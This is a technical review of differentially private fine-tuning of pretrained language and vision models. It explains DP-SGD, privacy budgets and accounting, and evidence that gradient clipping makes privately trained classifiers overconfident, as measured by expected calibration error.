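# Miscalibration and group unfairness in differentially private fine-tuning of pretrained language and vision models

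## How a pretrained model is fine-tuned with differential privacy

Differentially private fine-tuning adapts a pretrained neural network to sensitive data while limiting what the finished model can reveal about any single training example. A hospital might use it to turn a general image classifier into one that reads chest X-rays, or a software company to fit a language model to its customers' messages. This protection matters because large networks memorise parts of their training data, and researchers have extracted memorised examples from both language models and image classifiers. Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for database queries, puts a mathematical bound on that leakage, whatever else an attacker knows. It usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Researchers have also reported less visible problems, including overconfident predictions and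 accuracy losses that are larger for some groups of people than for others.

### The guarantee

Take two datasets, D and D′, identical except that one of them contains a single extra example. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible finished models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the output would not depend on the data, so the model could learn nothing. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) describes δ as the probability with which the plain ε guarantee may break, preferably smaller than one divided by the number of examples. For 100,000 examples, that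 is below 10⁻⁵.

*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023), a practical guide from Google, calls ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one for many applications, even though the factor e^ε rises from about 2.7 at ε = 1 to about 2,981 at ε = 8, which seems too large to give useful protection. The guide acknowledges that experts disagree about the ε ≤ 10 threshold.

Researchers tolerate ε = 8 partly because the value of ε alone is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, consider an attacker who wants to know whether a given record was in the training set and who accepts false alarms on 10% of the records that were not. Against one image classifier trained at ε = 8, this attacker can detect at most 61% of the training records. Someone who knew only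 that ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, without details of the training run, could not rule out a detection rate of 99.95%. For ε = 1 at the same δ, their formula gives a maximum detection rate of about 16%, not far above the 10% that blind guessing achieves. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, interpret ε = 8 to mean that an attacker who has narrowed a training example down to 18 equally likely candidates still cannot pick the right one with better than even odds.

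Values of ε are comparable only at the same δ. Gomez and colleagues show that ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private than ε = 6 with δ = 10⁻⁵. The usual guarantee also covers only a single training example, so a person who contributed fifty messages to the training set has weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step computes the gradient for a batch of examples, the direction of parameter change that would raise the model's error fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, and so a large effect on the model.

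DP-SGD limits how much each training example can influence the model, then adds noise to mask that influence. Abadi and colleagues gave the algorithm its standard form in 2016, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes the same procedure. Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a random batch, in which every example has the same chance of appearing.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example separately.
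3. Clip each gradient: multiply gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is its length and C is the clipping threshold. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it was.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size B and move the parameters θ against the result, scaled by the learning rate η.

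As one formula, with N standing for a draw of Gaussian noise:

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²I) ].

DP-Adam computes the same noisy average and hands it to Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter.

Suppose a batch holds two examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4), and the clipping threshold C is 1. The gradients have lengths 5 and 0.5, so clipping shortens the first to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged. This changes the average gradient from (1.65, 1.8) to (0.45, 0.2), which is about a fifth as long. A learning rate five times larger would compensate for the shorter length, but no learning rate can correct the change in direction, because the average now points about 24 degrees away from the first axis instead of about 47.

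A lower threshold increases the effect. With C = 0.1, the two gradients become (0.06, 0.08) and (0.06, −0.08), which have equal length, and the second coordinate cancels out in their average, (0.06, 0). Such a low threshold is close to normal practice. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* that their best models came from a threshold so low that it clipped almost every gradient throughout training.

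Unlike clipping, the noise does not bias the update, because it has mean zero. It hides whether any one example is in the dataset. After clipping, one example can change the sum of the gradients by at most C, and noise on the scale of σC masks a change of that size. ε depends on σ, the fraction of the dataset in each batch, and the number of steps, since each step reveals a little more about the data. It does not depend on C, because the noise scales with C.

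A privacy accountant is a procedure that adds up the privacy loss over thousands of training steps. A better accountant can give a much tighter bound on ε for the same training run. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, each batch contains 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training lasts 10,000 steps. The best earlier accounting method gives a bound of ε ≈ 9.34 for this run, while theirs gives ε ≈ 1.26.

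### Why large batches and few steps help

In the two-gradient example with C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise on each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is larger than either coordinate of the average itself, (0.45, 0.2). With 2,000 examples, half like the first and half like the second, the average is still (0.45, 0.2), but the standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.0005 per coordinate.

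With larger batches, each example takes part in more steps, so σ has to rise to keep ε the same. For a big dataset, the rise is slight at first. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that a batch K times larger cuts the noise in the average gradient by almost a factor of K, for the same ε and number of steps. Beyond a certain batch size, σ has to grow nearly as fast as the batch, so larger batches reduce the noise little further. That batch size is often far larger than those used in ordinary training.

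The number of training steps also affects how much noise a given privacy budget requires. Berrada and colleagues give an approximation in which ε scales with B√T/(σN), where T is the number of steps and N is the size of the dataset. Taking four times as many steps at the same ε therefore requires about twice the noise multiplier σ. If computing time limits training to a fixed number of passes through the data, larger batches reduce the number of steps. Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at ε = 3. Large batches with a high learning rate gave the best results, while the small batches and low learning rates customary in non-private fine-tuning did considerably worse. A researcher who turns on DP without changing the other settings will therefore overestimate how much privacy reduces performance.

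Too few steps can leave a model undertrained, however. Ponomareva and colleagues report that longer private training often helps despite the extra noise, up to a plateau. Computing time usually runs out before then. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) report in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* that one pass through the data is 10 to 30 times slower with DP-SGD than with SGD, mainly because DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for every example. Efficient software can reduce this slowdown considerably.

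### Starting from a pretrained model

Even with careful settings, private training from scratch works badly for large networks, because the classifier must learn everything from noisy updates, including edges, textures and the categories themselves. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, Soham De and colleagues (2022) reached 56.8% accuracy at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8, in results reproduced by Gomez and colleagues. With a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger public collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 94.7% at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8. The gap is larger on ImageNet itself. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, cite a best result of about 39% at ε = 8 without pretraining, compared with 86.8% at the far stricter ε = 1 for a model first trained on four billion web images.

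Developers first pretrain a model without DP on a large body of data that they treat as public. They then fine-tune it with DP on a smaller, sensitive dataset for a particular task. Because the pretrained model already represents grammar or shapes, fine-tuning only has to adjust the model, and a modest number of noisy training steps can be enough.

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, usually together with a new output layer for the task. A linear probe freezes the pretrained network and trains only a final linear layer on the features the network computes for each input. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses both methods. It fully fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words, and trains linear probes on two image networks. One is a vision transformer, which has the same basic architecture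 as current language models. The other is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which passes small learned filters across the image.

Low-rank adapters lie between the two. For a pretrained weight matrix W with a rows and b columns, the adapter adds a product LR, where L is an a × r matrix, R is r × b, and r is small. Only L and R change in training. If W is 1,000 × 1,000 and r = 16, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained less than 1% of the parameters of the larger version of RoBERTa in this general way. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the private model reached 87.8% accuracy at ε = 6.7, against 90.2% for ordinary full fine-tuning.

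Two studies suggest that the quality of the pretrained model matters most to the success of private fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 to turn tables of restaurant data into sentences and scored the output by its overlap with human-written text. At ε = 8, full fine-tuning scored 63.2 and adapters 63.4, while the same architecture trained privately from scratch scored 24.2. Because full fine-tuning did almost as well as adapters, training fewer parameters cannot be the main reason for the success, though Yu and colleagues give a plausible argument that it helps. DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate, so the total length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters trained. They argue that adapters confine the noise to a few directions and so protect what the model learned in pretraining. Both teams also found that larger pretrained models do better under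 DP, the reverse of what the noise argument alone predicts. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, privacy lowered the smaller RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI by 4.1 percentage points and the larger one's by 2.4.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 overstate how well private fine-tuning works. Every CIFAR-10 class also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has little left to learn from the supposedly private photographs. Medical data are a fairer test. Berrada and colleagues pretrained a convolutional network on 14 million ordinary images and privately fine-tuned it on CheXpert, a set of 224,000 chest X-rays. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it, was 89.2% at ε = 8 and 86.3% at ε = 1, compared with 90.0% for the same model without DP. Class overlap does not explain this result, but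 results from a single imaging domain may not hold for other sensitive data.

Small differences between private models warrant more caution than these large ones, because the added noise makes results vary from run to run and many papers report few runs. Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced the published figures for all eleven recent techniques they tested, but only seven delivered their full claimed improvement on other datasets or architectures.

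### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr and colleagues write that the pretraining data get "absolutely no privacy". If the pretraining data included a web page with someone's home address, a privately fine-tuned model may still reproduce the address. They therefore object to calling such models privacy-preserving without qualification, because the publicly accessible web contains information that its subjects never agreed to make public.

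Even for the fine-tuning data, the stated ε often covers only the final training run. Developers typically try many learning rates and thresholds first, and each trial on the sensitive data can leak information too. The usual accounting assumes that each batch is an independent random draw, but much software shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in their own experiments. The US standards agency NIST has published guidelines to help organisations evaluate vendors' claims of differential privacy.

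Within those limits, private fine-tuning now produces models accurate enough to use, but users may need to know more than a model's average accuracy. A doctor who sees a diagnosis with 95% confidence will rely on that figure, yet Zhang and colleagues found private models overconfident even where they were nearly as accurate as non-private ones. Average accuracy can also stay high when a model has become much worse for one group of patients. Earlier studies reported that DP widens gaps between groups, whereas Berrada and colleagues saw no systematic widening in their X-ray models. Can users trust the confidence of a privately fine-tuned model, and does privacy affect its performance equally across groups?

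## Calibration error in privately fine-tuned models

The few studies that have measured confidence under differential privacy mostly find private models worse calibrated than non-private ones, usually because they are overconfident. The difference ranges from negligible to severe. Overconfidence matters if, for example, a hospital lets a classifier handle every X-ray it reads with at least 90% confidence and sends the rest to a radiologist. This is safe only if those readings are right at least 90% of the time.

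### How to measure calibration

A classifier computes a score for each class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 67%. The model predicts the most probable class, and its confidence is the probability of that class.

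The strictest definition, canonical calibration, applies to the whole list of probabilities. Among all the inputs for which the model outputs 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox, exactly 70% must be cats, 20% dogs and 10% foxes. With hundreds of classes nobody can check this, because hardly any two inputs produce the same list. Zhang and colleagues therefore use top-label calibration, which concerns only the predicted class ŷ and its confidence. If Y is the true class, a model is calibrated in this sense when

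Pr[Y = ŷ | confidence = p] = p for every p.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. A researcher sorts n test predictions into M bins by confidence, finds the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin Bₘ, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), calls ECE the most common calibration measure in deep learning.

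Suppose a model makes ten predictions. Five have a confidence of 90%, and three of those are right. Three have a confidence of 70%, and two are right. The last two have a confidence of 50%, and one is right. Then

ECE = 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.90| + 0.3 × |0.67 − 0.70| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.50| ≈ 0.16.

On average, the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 16 percentage points, and no bin has an accuracy above its confidence.

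Calibration differs from accuracy. If the three confidence levels were 99%, 95% and 90% instead, the model would still get six answers right, but its ECE would be 0.36. Calibration also differs from ranking, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Raising the confidence levels this way keeps the ten predictions in the same order, so a hospital that sends the least confident half to a radiologist would send the same five. If the model instead had 60% confidence in all ten predictions, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help the hospital choose which ones to check.

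If a model is only ever overconfident, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate. The model in this example would reach that limit, an ECE of 0.40, if it were 100% confident every time.

### Private and non-private models on seven tasks

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, on MNLI and three other text tasks. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing, and in SST-2 whether a sentence from a film review is positive. For images, they trained linear probes on ResNet-50 features for CIFAR-10 and on vision transformer features for SUN397 (scenes) and Food101 (dishes). These are the results at ε = 8.

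| Task | Accuracy, private | Accuracy, non-private | ECE, private | ECE, non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 83.0% | 0.090 | 0.079 |
| SUN397 | 68.4% | 70.4% | 0.130 | 0.106 |
| Food101 | 75.8% | 82.5% | 0.154 | 0.035 |
| MNLI | 82.8% | 86.4% | 0.166 | 0.070 |
| QNLI | 85.0% | 91.4% | 0.149 | 0.028 |
| QQP | 86.9% | 90.4% | 0.130 | 0.089 |
| SST-2 | 89.2% | 93.2% | 0.105 | 0.043 |

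The private model has higher ECE than the non-private model on all seven tasks, but the gap varies widely. Its ECE is more than five times as high on QNLI and more than four times as high on Food101. On CIFAR-10 it is only 14% higher, a difference so small that it might not replicate.

On the text tasks, the private models are almost as overconfident as their accuracy allows. The QNLI model has an error rate of 0.150 and an ECE of 0.149, and the other three models' ECEs are nearly as close to their error rates. This happens when a model is close to 100% confident in every answer, right or wrong, and Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted the MNLI model's confidences.

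They describe the SUN397 model the same way, but the description does not fit its ECE at ε = 8. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so this model's average confidence can be at most about 81%. The description fits better at ε = 3, where the ECE rises to 0.281. Food101's ECE also rises at ε = 3, from 0.154 to 0.246, while CIFAR-10's hardly changes.

The private model stayed almost certain even when Zhang and colleagues made the labels less predictable, so its confidence doesn't seem to be just that of a very good model on tasks with clear answers. They corrupted the training labels of MNLI, which has three classes. In one version, they replaced each label, with probability 0.6, with a class drawn at random. The original label then survives 40% of the time and is redrawn by chance another 20%, so even the best possible model could be only 60% confident of predicting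 such a label. The private model's confidences still clustered at 100%.

Overconfidence persisted on unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues tested the text models on related datasets without further training, and the private model had the higher ECE in eight of nine tests. The exception was the QQP model on MRPC, a set of paraphrases, where the private model had an ECE of 0.252 and the non-private one 0.264. Both kinds of model did badly on several of the new datasets. On HANS, which contains sentence pairs designed to reveal reliance on word overlap, the private MNLI model was right 52% of the time and had an ECE of 0.479, compared with 67% and 0.269 for the non-private model. Zhang and colleagues describe the differences as smaller than on the original tasks. The ratios are smaller, but six of the nine absolute differences are larger.

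### Whether lower accuracy explains the difference

Privacy raised ECE the most on Food101 and QNLI, and it also reduced accuracy the most on these two tasks, by more than six percentage points each. Less accurate models tend to be worse calibrated, so privacy might damage calibration only indirectly, by reducing accuracy.

This is quite plausible for the smallest effects. On CIFAR-10, privacy lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and raised ECE by only 1.1 points. If both models err only towards overconfidence, privacy also lowered average confidence slightly, but by less than it lowered accuracy.

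Lower accuracy does not explain the large increases in expected calibration error (ECE) under private training. Zhang and colleagues stopped training non-private models early, when their accuracy came within one percentage point of the private models' accuracy, and the difference in ECE remained. In their other results, the private QNLI model was 72.9% accurate on SciTail, a set of school science questions, and the non-private one 74.5%, but their ECEs were 0.267 and 0.069. On RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, the private QNLI model was more accurate (56.6% against 52.0%) but still had the higher ECE (0.441 against 0.304). When the privacy budget for SUN397 fell from 8 to 3, accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point while ECE more than doubled.

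Zhang and colleagues also trained private MNLI models at several values of ε. The models fell along a straight line when plotted by accuracy and ECE, and the non-private model had a much lower ECE than an extension of the line would predict. They conclude that accuracy and calibration are related differently under private training. This result is weaker evidence than the comparison of matched models, because any group of models with confidence close to 100% will lie near a line on which ECE equals the error rate, whatever the cause of their confidence. The non-private model's distance from the line does show that it differs from the private models in more than accuracy.

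Another possible explanation is that DP-SGD acts like a regularizer, a technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, because it limits how much the model can learn from any one example. Zhang and colleagues compared it with three common regularizers on MNLI: weight decay, which keeps parameters small; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; and early stopping. A non-private model with heavy dropout was 83.8% accurate, only one percentage point better than the private model, but its ECE was 0.063, compared with 0.166 for the private model. A non-private model stopped after two passes through the data reached 84.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.029. Ordinary regularization can evidently reduce accuracy about as much as DP-SGD does without making a model nearly as overconfident.

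Overfitting does not explain the miscalibration either. Non-private networks are often well calibrated on their training data but overconfident on new data, because they have partly memorised the training examples. When Zhang and colleagues tracked a private QNLI model during training, its ECE was similarly high on the training and test data. Private training had made the model treat seen and unseen examples alike, as intended, but the model was overconfident on both. The team's later experiments suggest that gradient clipping is the main cause.

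### How much depends on the non-private model

In the regularization experiments, three non-private settings (a weight decay of 0.1, a dropout rate of 0.1 and eight passes through the data) all have an ECE of 0.187, which is higher than the private model's 0.166. If the 0.187 figure were right, it would undermine the MNLI comparison.

All three entries come from one training run, because the settings are the defaults and Zhang and colleagues explain in an appendix that they reused the default results. The reported ECE is also hard to believe. It exceeds 0.132, the most that overconfidence alone could produce at the run's accuracy of 86.8%, so the model would also have to be markedly underconfident in some of its predictions. Yet a run with six passes instead of eight has an ECE of 0.036, and on SciTail the eight-pass model has an ECE of 0.084, similar to its neighbours. A misprint seems the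 most likely explanation, though only the original outputs could settle the question. If the figure is genuine, a non-private model with default settings was worse calibrated than the private one.

Even excluding that run, the choice of baseline changes the size of the effect considerably. The non-private ECE on MNLI is 0.070 in the main comparison but between 0.029 and 0.063 in the regularization experiments, so the private model's ECE is 2.4 to 5.8 times as high, depending on the baseline. A claim such as "privacy quadruples calibration error" thus depends partly on how the non-private model was trained.

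The non-private model may itself be poorly calibrated. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* that ordinary fine-tuning can leave language models severely miscalibrated, which they attribute to the models having far more parameters than the task requires. A fair test of privacy's effect on calibration would compare private and non-private models tuned with equal care, over several runs each. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much their ECE varies between runs.

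### Other measurements

Two earlier studies found the same pattern on a smaller scale. In one, *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics*, Knolle, Ziller and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer convolutional network from scratch on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.5, DP-SGD reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 96.7% and raised ECE from 0.002 to 0.021.

Their other experiment is closer to current practice. They froze EfficientNet-B1, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained two new layers to recognise bacterial and viral pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. The non-private model was 85.7% accurate with an ECE of 0.053. At ε = 6, the private model was 78.3% accurate with an ECE of 0.179, and its confidences clustered at the extremes. If both models err only towards overconfidence, average confidence rose from about 91% to about 96%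 while accuracy fell by seven percentage points.

Bu, Wang and Long (2021), in *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, trained only the last block of layers of BERT, a pretrained language model with 108 million parameters, on SNLI, a task much like MNLI. At ε = 1.25 the private model had an ECE of 0.220, compared with 0.130 for the non-private model. Accuracy fell from 85.4% to 74.1%, a larger change than the rise in ECE, and the non-private model was already about as overconfident as its error rate allowed. Because the paper did not compare models of equal accuracy, its result does not show that privacy made BERT more confident.

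The experiment by Bu and colleagues shows how poorly a model's confidence can match its accuracy during private training. Log loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Test accuracy kept improving in the experiment, but log loss did not fall, and late in training it was 1.79. The model was right about three quarters of the time, yet its log loss was higher than the 1.10 that a model would score by always assigning a probability of one third to each of the three classes.

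More recent work has added little. Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), in *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, measured ECE on MNIST over five runs at each privacy level. With DP-SGD, ECE fell from 0.034 at ε = 0.5 to 0.023 at ε = 8, and varied between runs by only 0.002 to 0.003. They write that all private methods were worse calibrated than non-private training but give no non-private figure, and MNIST is too easy a task to reveal much about fine-tuned models. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites earlier studies for the claim that clipping causes miscalibration, and adds that this matters for systems that output a set of possible labels large enough to include the right one with a chosen frequency. A miscalibrated model needs larger sets, which are less useful for making decisions.

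### How far to trust ECE

ECE is an estimate whose value depends on the bins. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out within a wide bin. Using many narrow bins leaves few predictions in each, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy inflate the total. Small test sets worsen this inflation. WNLI, one of the datasets on which Zhang and colleagues tested the MNLI and QNLI models, has 71 labelled examples for evaluation, so a single answer changes accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

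One alternative to ECE covers all classes instead of only the predicted one, and another adjusts the bins so that each holds a similar number of predictions. Knolle and colleagues computed both and found negligible differences from ECE. Binning hardly matters for the private text models of Zhang and colleagues, because nearly all predictions have confidence close to 100% and the ECE is close to the error rate with any reasonable choice of bins. The choice of bins could matter more for the difference of 0.011 on CIFAR-10.

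Some published values are also inconsistent. Bu and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and report an average confidence of 75.3% and an accuracy of 47.6% for the private model. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between the two, which is 0.277, but their table lists 0.200. Both figures are well above the 0.139 they report for the non-private model.

A low overall ECE can hide large calibration errors in parts of the data. If a model is 80% confident on every input, and is right on 90% of news articles and 70% of medical notes, its ECE over an equal mixture of the two is zero. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) shows that large language models are much worse calibrated on some individual domains than on the pooled data.

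ECE also does not measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones, which matters to a hospital that wants to send doubtful cases to a radiologist. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) found that privacy made classifiers worse at choosing which inputs to decline, even after adjusting for its effect on overall accuracy. To match a non-private model's accuracy on the inputs it answered, a private model had to decline considerably more inputs, and the number grew as ε fell. Privacy therefore seems to make confidence less informative as well as too high.

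### Larger language models

No one appears to have published a measurement of ECE for a current large language model fine-tuned with DP. The largest language models in the studies above are RoBERTa-base and BERT, which are much smaller than current models and which those studies used as classifiers with two or three possible answers. The image results are similarly limited, because the private CIFAR-10 model of Zhang and colleagues was 79.5% accurate, while Soham De and colleagues reached 96.7% at the same ε.

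The nearest evidence on a larger model points the other way. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a text generator with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles at ε = 8 and ε = 16. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. They counted how many tokens it takes to cover 90% of the probability and computed the distribution's entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. By both measures, the private models were less certain than the non-private one, and the ε = 8 model was the least certain.

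A flatter distribution is not necessarily miscalibrated, although Ramesh and colleagues discuss it as a form of miscalibration. A model that has learned less about a subject should be less certain about it. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines a text generator's calibration error as the difference between its entropy and its log loss. Entropy is the log loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct, so a model is calibrated when the two are equal, even if both are high, and overconfident when its log loss is higher than its entropy.

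The training settings also differed. The non-private model trained on batches of 8 sequences for 15 passes through the data, while the private models trained on batches of 4,096 for 20 passes. The non-private model therefore received about 380 times as many updates, and Ramesh and colleagues found that it had moved much further from the original GPT-J. The private models may be underconfident, or the extra updates may have made the non-private model overconfident. Comparing each model's entropy with its log loss on the same held-out articles would distinguish these explanations, but Ramesh and colleagues did not do this.

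## Why gradient clipping makes a model overconfident

Most of the evidence suggests that DP-SGD makes models overconfident mainly through clipping rather than noise. Confident mistakes produce the largest gradients, which normally reduce a model's confidence, so clipping them allows confidence to rise. Noise probably contributes too, at least in some runs.

### How clipping upsets the balance

Classifiers usually learn by minimising log loss. Suppose there are two classes, p is the probability that the model assigns to the positive class, and y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the model's score is p − y. Each positive example therefore pushes the score up with a force of 1 − p, and each negative example pushes it down with a force of p. Training settles where the two cancel out. If a fraction q of some group of similar inputs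 has positive labels, this happens when

q(1 − p) = (1 − q)p,

which means p = q. Ordinary training thus tends towards calibrated probabilities, as long as the model is flexible enough to reach them and does not memorise individual labels.

When the model is highly confident, for example at p = 0.95, a positive example pushes p up with a force of only 0.05, while a negative example, which the model is getting confidently wrong, pushes it down with a force of 0.95. A clipping threshold of 0.5 nearly halves the downward force and leaves the upward force unchanged. The upward pushes now outweigh the downward ones in total, so p rises until the upward pushes weaken enough to balance the clipped downward ones.

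As an illustration, take a model with a single weight, which serves as its score, and a single type of input, for which 80% of the labels are positive. Each gradient has size |p − y|. With clipping, the forces balance when

0.8(1 − p) = 0.2C, so p = 1 − C/4, for C up to 0.8.

With a clipping threshold of C = 0.8, the model settles at the correct confidence of 80%. It settles at 87.5% with C = 0.5 and at 97.5% with C = 0.1. In all three cases it predicts the positive class every time and is right 80% of the time, so clipping changes only its confidence.

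The same calculation for other inputs gives p = 1 − C(1 − q)/q. At C = 0.1, an input with 60% positive labels gets a predicted probability of 93.3%, and one with 95% gets 99.5%. Clipping moves the predictions for clear and ambiguous inputs into the same narrow range, much as Zhang and colleagues saw in their experiment with corrupted labels.

Real networks have much longer gradients than the one-weight model. Each gradient equals p − y multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to all the parameters. If the score's gradient has a length of 100, a threshold of 0.1 acts like a threshold of 0.001 in the one-weight model, where the balance lies at 99.98%. If the threshold is so low that every gradient is clipped to the same length, each example has equal influence on the update. The 80% then always outweigh the 20%, and confidence keeps rising until training stops.

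The bias comes from the asymmetry between right and wrong labels. *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (2021) notes that clipping does not cause this bias in linear regression with errors symmetric about zero, because it shrinks positive and negative gradients alike. But in logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, clipping makes the estimates inconsistent, meaning they stay wrong no matter how much data one collects.

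### What theory adds

*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) proves that clipping the gradients of a two-class linear model is equivalent to training it on a different loss. The new loss has the same slope as log loss where the gradient is shorter than the clipping threshold C, and continues as a straight line where the gradient would be longer. It therefore penalizes confident mistakes less than log loss does.

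Song and colleagues also construct a case in which clipping does great damage. Two thirds of the examples have a feature value of 1/2 and a positive label, and the rest have a feature value of 1 and a negative label. A single weight multiplies the feature to give the score. Without clipping, the best weight is 0 and the model assigns 50% to everything. With a clipping threshold C below 1/4, the weight moves to 2 log(1/C − 1), which is about 4.4 at C = 0.1. The model is then 98.8% confident that the negative examples are positive, and its average log loss rises from 0.69 to 1.54. They show that, given enough data, a model trained with privacy noise stays close to this bad solution.

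The argument is less exact with three or more classes. Song and colleagues prove that clipped gradients then do not correspond to any single loss function, even in a linear model, and the same is true of common neural networks. Forces can still balance at some point, but training is not guaranteed to move steadily towards it. For a network such as RoBERTa, the balance argument is a plausible explanation that needs experimental support.

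### Changing the threshold and removing clipping

Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea by training a logistic regression to separate two overlapping clouds of 5,000 synthetic points each. They kept ε at 8 and raised the clipping threshold C from 0.1 to 1, then 10 (an appendix gives the values as 0.1, 0.5 and 1). Accuracy barely changed, but ECE fell substantially.

When the test was repeated with RoBERTa on MNLI, raising C lowered ECE only slightly. This supports the clipping explanation only weakly, but it is not strong evidence against it, because if gradients are very long, even a much higher threshold still clips most of them. If gradients in the one-weight model were 100 times as long, raising C from 0.1 to 10 would lower confidence only from 99.98% to 97.5%. Raising C at a fixed ε also increases the noise, which has a standard deviation of σC, so the test reduces one possible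 cause of miscalibration while increasing another.

Zhang and colleagues then removed clipping and kept the noise. ECE fell dramatically and accuracy rose. A model trained this way has no privacy guarantee, but the result shows that noise alone did not make it overconfident. This evidence is weaker if the noise was small relative to the unclipped gradients. At the default threshold of 0.1 for text, noise that is large compared with clipped gradients may be tiny compared with unclipped ones. Noise could still do harm in combination with clipping, and Zhang and colleagues do not report a test of clipping without noise.

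### Clipping without noise

*Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) comes close to that missing test, but with a different training method. They fine-tuned the larger version of RoBERTa with zeroth-order optimization, which doesn't compute gradients directly. It shifts all the parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and uses the difference in loss to set how far to move them. They clipped this difference for each example and added no noise.

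On SNLI, the unclipped model had an ECE of 0.021. Clipping raised it to 0.107 at a threshold of 50 and to 0.137 at a threshold of 10, with most predictions above 90% confidence. Clipping also raised average accuracy over five runs, from 80.9% to between 82.6% and 83.0%, so neither noise nor lower accuracy can explain the overconfidence here.

Gollapudi and colleagues prove that, on average, clipping at a threshold c multiplies a gradient of length ‖g‖ by

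2Φ(c/‖g‖) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A gradient as long as the threshold keeps 68% of its weight, and one ten times as long keeps 8%. At the point where ordinary training would stop, the reweighted gradients generally no longer cancel, so the model moves on to a different solution. In their runs that solution had a higher log loss on the training data as well as the test data (about 0.70 at a threshold of 10, against 0.45 without clipping).

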